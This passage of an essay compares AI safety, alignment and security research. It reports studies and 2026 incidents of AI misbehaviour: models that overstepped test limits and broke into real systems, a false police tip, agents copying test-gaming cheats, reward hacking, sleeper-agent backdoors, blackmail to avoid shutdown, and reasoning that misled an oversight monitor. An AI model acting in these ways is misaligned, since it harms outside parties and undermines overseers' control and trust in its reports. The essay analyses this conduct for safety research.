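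Co-authorship also shows a divide between safety and ethics research, though perhaps a smaller one than the share of within-field collaborations suggests. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. They also found that chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, fewer than the 21.5% they expected by chance. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers were further from one another than from safety researchers.

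Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to judge how far each of 3,555 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field, and found that 95.4% did not engage with it. They call this disengagement, though it need not be deliberate. A paper on a better way to train a reward model, for example, has little reason to discuss the ethics literature.

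All three studies treat security and alignment as parts of safety, so none of them measures the distance between the two. Roytburg and Miller's search terms for safety include "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "reward hacking", and Silva's definition covers both aligning and securing a model.

The closest thing to a measurement of the distance between alignment and security research is an earlier review, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They mapped which terms appear together in 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, and the terms for adversarial attacks and defences formed a separate cluster from those for reinforcement learning. When they sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed, undesirable behaviour, which includes a system's resistance to correction, was the least common of eight types. But they collected the papers in November 2023, only months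 after the suffix attack on chatbots, and left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish much of their work. The review therefore misses many of these researchers. Alignment researchers also have no equivalent of the big security conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety and had to assemble their later collection of papers partly from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers.

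Evidence on what security researchers reward is a little better. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 189 to 90 at security conferences and journals, but the numbers were nearly equal at AI venues, 332 to 297. Zhang's explanation is that one success is enough to validate an attack, whereas people expect a defence to hold against everything. This fits the security definition of harm, under which a demonstrated violation counts as a result even if nobody has suffered from it. The counts are only a rough guide because they depend on the surveys' topics. One survey of attacks on image classifiers and similar models cited 34 times as many attacks as defences. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, so publications probably understate the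 amount of defence work.

Funders have sometimes written the division into their rules. Qi and colleagues report that the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded such research in a separate programme. Two programmes are too few to establish how funding is divided across the field, but researchers applying to the National Science Foundation programme had a practical reason to leave attackers out of their proposals.

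Some security researchers have moved into alignment. Carlini (2025) announced in *Career Update* a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, at first for a year, to continue work on adversarial machine learning. In a note on *Career Update*, the blogger Simon Willison attributes the move partly to Carlini's frustration at how hard it had become to publish research at Google DeepMind. The training programme MATS lists Carlini on its page *Nicholas Carlini* as a mentor on topics that include the alignment subjects of scheming and deception by models. However, Carlini is unusually prominent, and one career is weak evidence of how many security researchers have made the same change or whether they now think about harm differently.

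Counts of papers also can't show what researchers believe. Two people may agree or disagree on what counts as harm regardless of whether they write together or share an office. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not attempt to study the communities themselves, which they say would take fieldwork by sociologists and anthropologists.

### From Safety to Security in Britain

The choice between "safety" and "security" became government policy in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It also gained a team on criminal misuse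 and was to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, bias had never been a large part of the work, and the new name mostly described what the staff were already doing. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group, took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI. It warned that the AI systems used for these purposes have security weaknesses of their own.

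"Security" in the new name means national security, which is not what most computer security researchers mean by the word. The institute tests whether models could help someone attack the public, so it protects the country rather than the model. This is safety work by Khlaaf's definitions, because it protects the surroundings from the system, but much of it is security work by Lin and colleagues' definitions, because it deals with people who mean to do harm.

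Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, to explain the new name. He kept one alignment concern in scope, warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He left bias, such as a model refusing one group's legitimate requests, to other programmes in his department. The renamed institute can therefore study weapon instructions, agents that leak information and, if the danger is serious enough, agents that cheat unprompted.

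## What does a threat model miss when nobody is attacking?

A threat model describes an attacker, but Carlini argues that it can also help a developer whose agent cheats unprompted. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he told alignment researchers that he thinks about attackers partly because they reveal the worst a system can do. If someone trying to make a model fail can't manage it, he said, the model won't fail that way by chance either. He applied this to a typical alignment worry, that a model might happen to discover how to deceive its user.

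This is the best case for the security view, because it would let one kind of test cover both misuse and misalignment.

### From a failed attack to a safe model

Carlini's argument needs three premises:

1. The attacker can try every input that the model might meet in ordinary use.
2. The attacker searches well enough to find an input that causes the failure, if one exists.
3. The attacker is looking for the same failure that worries the developer.

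If all three hold and the attacker finds nothing, ordinary use causes no harm either, because its average harm can't exceed the worst harm an attacker could cause with the same inputs. A developer who could show that the worst case is zero wouldn't need to know anything about how people use the model.

Nobody observes the worst case. A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. If testers try 10,000 randomly chosen inputs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 failures a day for a model that gets ten million requests a day. Skilled attackers search much better than chance, but nobody can say how much better. Carlini said text might be easier to defend than images because there are far fewer possible texts than pictures, but he thought text defences would be much harder to evaluate.

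The premise about inputs is especially hard to satisfy for agents. An agent that works for a day reads thousands of things, many of which result from its own earlier actions, so a tester has to reproduce a whole situation instead of a single message. The premise about aims is doubtful too. People who attack chatbots mostly want forbidden answers, and few would have thought to make a Claude model send a false tip about a murder to a police website, as one did in July 2026.

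Carlini also treats a failure without an attacker as a random event. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it detects strong evidence that it isn't being tested. Its failures would then occur in the situations that testers find hardest to imitate, and testers would learn little about them from a long series of clean tests. Hubinger's sleeper agents got through adversarial training in a similar way, though a planted cue triggered their misbehavior.

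For now, nobody can use the argument to certify anything, because attackers who try hard enough still get through the best-defended language models. Carlini advised researchers to choose an alignment problem that doesn't contain the adversarial example problem, because they will lose if they have to solve both. They can follow this advice only if nothing in alignment acts as an attacker.

### Training as the attacker

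According to FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), most proposals for aligning a powerful system depend on a second, *helper* system to train or check it, such as the reward model in training from human feedback. Training pushes the main model towards whatever the helper scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. The adversary may therefore be just a simple optimisation procedure.

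Suppose a reward model gives 999 of 1,000 possible answers the correct score, between 0 and 10, but gives one string of gibberish a 15. Someone who checks its scores at random will find it 99.9% accurate. A language model trained until it gets the highest possible score will write the gibberish every time. The gibberish is an adversarial example for the reward model, though nobody set out to find it.

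Real reward models do sometimes give high scores to gibberish, even when developers keep updating them during training. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and train for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $R(y)$ is the score for an answer $y$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their answers differ. The original model would almost never have written the gibberish, so with a large enough $\beta$ the penalty outweighs the extra points. The penalty is much like the limit on how far an attacker may change a picture, and it has a similar weakness. The model can still exploit any flaw close to its starting point, and a larger $\beta$ leaves it less room to improve.

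FAR.AI's researchers rated the risk of several approaches by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. They rated the risk "high" for training on a reward model and for scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that people couldn't judge alone. Imitating human examples got a lower rating because it rewards a model only for matching the examples. So did tools that check a finished model, because the model isn't trained to satisfy them. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, but their reasoning is sound.

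A final check becomes much weaker if the developer can try again. FAR.AI expects that a company won't abandon an expensive model because it failed one test, and will instead adjust the training and repeat the test. Suppose every version has the same flaw, and each test has an independent 10% chance of missing it. After ten versions, the chance that at least one has passed is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

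People can correct a helper during training, but only if they notice the problem. FAR.AI mentions a case in which training produced a robot that fooled the human judges by appearing to grasp an object without doing so.

### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

These flaws might disappear as helpers become more capable. FAR.AI tested this in the board game Go. A Go program is built to win against an opponent who is trying to beat it, so exploitable flaws should be especially hard to find there.

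Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A program that started from random play was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a version with extra protection.

Letting KataGo look further ahead stopped one attack but not another. An early attack won 99% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead, but lost when KataGo examined 32 positions per move. A later attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, even though about 2,000 are enough to make it strongly superhuman.

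The attacking program plays Go badly enough for amateurs to beat it. It beats KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. Unchanged, it won only about 3% of its games against two other superhuman programs. But a Go player on the team adapted the strategy within a few games and then frequently beat one of those programs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues then tested three ways to repair the flaw: training on positions that people had constructed to show it, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

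This refutes the idea that superhuman ability automatically brings robustness, but it is weaker evidence about systems with broader abilities. KataGo was known to be poor at positions that require careful counting, and a more general system might not have such a gap. FAR.AI's researchers took this possibility seriously, but in 2023 they gave only a 20% chance that anyone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed the economy and society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. By "solve" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. They therefore preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when the helper system has flaws.

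### The security mindset and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, had already wanted alignment researchers to think like security engineers for years. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue about secure software, distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each of them, from a *security mindset*, which means looking for a design that stays safe even if the list of attacks is incomplete. To protect a file of users' passwords, someone with ordinary paranoia would make the file harder to access, while someone with a security mindset would store only scrambled versions, from which a thief can't easily recover the passwords.

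The worry with AI is that a powerful optimiser will find whatever any list of patches leaves out. Safety would then have to rest on a few simple assumptions that people can check.

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that machine learning resembles neither security nor rocket engineering, and that intuitions from those fields mislead people about it. Machine learning is more forgiving in some ways. Researchers can average the weights of two fine-tuned versions of a model and often get a better model, whereas averaging two ciphers would produce nonsense.

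Pope's main argument was that security products face attackers who adapt, while alignment researchers face an intelligent adversary only if they have already created one. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and change their methods. Pope considered an alignment technique that produces good values 99% of the time close to a solution, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat the technique.

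FAR.AI's argument, from the same month, is a partial reply. Gradient descent works the same way in every training run, but within a run it keeps moving the model towards whatever the reward model overrates. Developers who retrain a model until it passes a test also favour models that exploit the test's weaknesses. Pope could answer that these are faults of particular techniques, and that imitation mostly avoids them, as FAR.AI's own ratings suggest. But imitation alone is unlikely to make a model much more capable than the people it imitates, so companies that want more capable agents have a strong reason to use reinforcement learning.

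The 99% is also ambiguous. If it means that one model in a hundred turns out badly, a company that trains a few models a year may never see a bad one. If it means that every model behaves badly in 1% of situations, an agent that meets a thousand situations a day will behave badly in about ten of them.

Much of this disagreement depends on how models fail. Pope's optimism looks reasonable if their failures are unrelated to one another, but treating training as an adversary makes more sense if the failures consistently favour finishing the task or getting a high score.

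### Bad code and broader misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported a failure that few people had expected from either point of view. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and an assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selection of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

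The flawed code alone didn't make the model hostile. When the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that, without that stated reason, the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code. The hostile model also differed from a jailbroken one, since it still refused many harmful requests.

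Flaws in ordinary training tasks can have a similar effect. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of an experimental model trained on real coding tasks from Claude's development, some of which could be passed by cheating. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to. The researchers had deliberately given it information about ways to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen without that information. They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, though the model still cheated.

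A threat model for poisoned data would cover someone who slips bad examples into a training set, but not a developer who adds them by accident. It would also lead testers to look for insecure code rather than for hostility in conversations about other subjects. However, researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model that had become misaligned from training on bad examples. An intelligent adversary would be harder to get rid of, so this result favours Pope.

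### Real systems, no attacker

Until 2026, most of the evidence of misbehaviour without an attacker came from laboratory experiments. That year, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In September it published a detailed assessment of four incidents, all from cybersecurity exercises that the same outside partner had built. In each, a model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The instructions stated there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

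Anthropic considered the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published malicious software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems but stopped when it realised that they were real. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

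Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic had largely taken this at face value. Its researchers then restarted the model from various points in the run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without having done the earlier work were much more likely to interpret the system as real.

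Anthropic concluded that the models had shown *biased reasoning* and *recklessness*, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* gave a simpler account, in which the environment accidentally misled the model and the model believed it. That account fits the prompt's false statement about internet access, but it doesn't explain why separate copies interpreted the same evidence differently.

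These errors favoured finishing the task, so they weren't random. They also misled one of Anthropic's safeguards, a monitor that reads models' reasoning. When Anthropic ran it on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor accepted the claim that everything was simulated and raised no alarm. The reasoning worked like an adversarial example for the monitor, though Anthropic found no attempt by the model to evade oversight. Other monitors did better, and the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

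Anthropic's tests before release had given no indication of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. In a simulated version the company built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

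The configuration mistake can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a British test where the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of that test's 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Other cases came from more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind access restrictions, or got round limits on a tool for reading web pages. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

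The false police tip came from an exercise in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its tip form. The site marked the message as spam, and it never reached the police. Anthropic calls most of the behaviours in its October report *persistence*, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

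Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the July and August cases to alignment problems as well as to a failure of operational security. A security engineer could reasonably reply that isolating the test environment would have prevented the four incidents, and Anthropic agrees. But isolation protects the outside world from the model only during the test, and doesn't change what the model will do when a customer gives it internet access because the job requires it.

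### Cheating that spreads

A group of agents can misbehave much more than one agent would alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents worked on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule.

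Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's earlier code. The file labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests, including the faulty one. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated. Much of the increase came from telling agents, in one sentence of the instructions, that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

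Once a cheat appeared in the file as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

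Catching a cheat didn't stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result for a filter, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file went on to cheat, because rejected work remained visible to everyone. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents in the team chat worked well only before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was labelled as accepted in the file.

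Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. The file had no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

The effect carried over to new problems only in some conditions. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, the difference mostly disappeared, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with one faulty test. The results show that cheating can spread quickly, but not how often it does in companies that use teams of agents.

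An attacker who could write in the shared file would probably have found this weakness quickly, which supports Carlini's view that thinking about attackers helps find other failures. But testers would have had to recognise the file as a possible source of attacks, even though it normally contains only colleagues' work. A tester who examined one agent at a time would have reported the 7%.

### Models as insiders

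Security staff call someone who does damage using legitimate access an *insider threat*. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic applied the term to AI in *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats* (2025), which tested models as employees of invented companies. In one scenario, a model reads emails suggesting that an executive plans to shut it down, and learns that the executive is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to reveal the affair, and models from other companies behaved similarly. The Jerusalem Post puts the highest rate of blackmail and similar misconduct at 96%, and reports that such misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals.

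*Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, by Microsoft's chief executive (Nadella, 2026), explicitly sets aside the problem of alignment and recommends treating all advanced models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies should therefore limit what a model can reach, keep records it can't alter, and let an authorised person stop it mid-task. These controls have to sit outside the model, following a 1970s principle that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions.

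This approach is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know why a model misbehaves. A locked connection would have stopped Mythos 5 whether it was deceived, reckless or malicious. The approach also corrects a weakness of many older threat models, which assume that the attacker is outside the system and that everything inside is safe to trust.

But the word "insider" suggests a motive. Companies look for employees with grudges, debts or divided loyalties, and deter the rest with the threat of dismissal or prosecution. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempts to hide evidence, in the four incidents it assessed. If anything, the models pursued the task too hard. Someone watching for disloyalty could easily miss an agent that does what its employer asked by unacceptable means. Many of Vaid's agents started cheating because of one sentence about how their work was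 marked, which few employees would do.

The blackmail tests fit the insider picture better. A 2026 follow-up by Anthropic describes agentic misalignment as a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. Even so, the motive may have a different source from a human insider's. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If so, the model may have been following a familiar story rather than defending a lasting interest of its own. The harm to the victim would be the same, but the remedy would be different, since a developer can change a model's training data.

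Anthropic says it has removed this behaviour from newer models. This is hard to check with the original scenarios, because models have come to recognise them. Claude Haiku 4.5 often said it was being tested. Anthropic said it withheld the model's full results because it didn't trust them to represent what the model would do in a real situation of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Controls designed for people can also fail when a company applies them to models. Banks require two employees to approve a large payment because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or join the same fraud. But two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, and attacks on language models often transfer even between different models. Nadella therefore wants companies to use a variety of models and not to let any model verify its own work. That should help, though Vaid's results suggest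 that agents that can read one another's work may lose some independence.

Risk assessments often separate harmful people from harmful models. Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage covers harm caused largely by a model's own actions and leaves out threats in which a person's intentional wrongdoing is central, while jailbreak assessments start with the person who intends harm. Both could miss a case in which someone plants a single accepted cheat in a file shared by a team of agents, because the agents would do the rest themselves.
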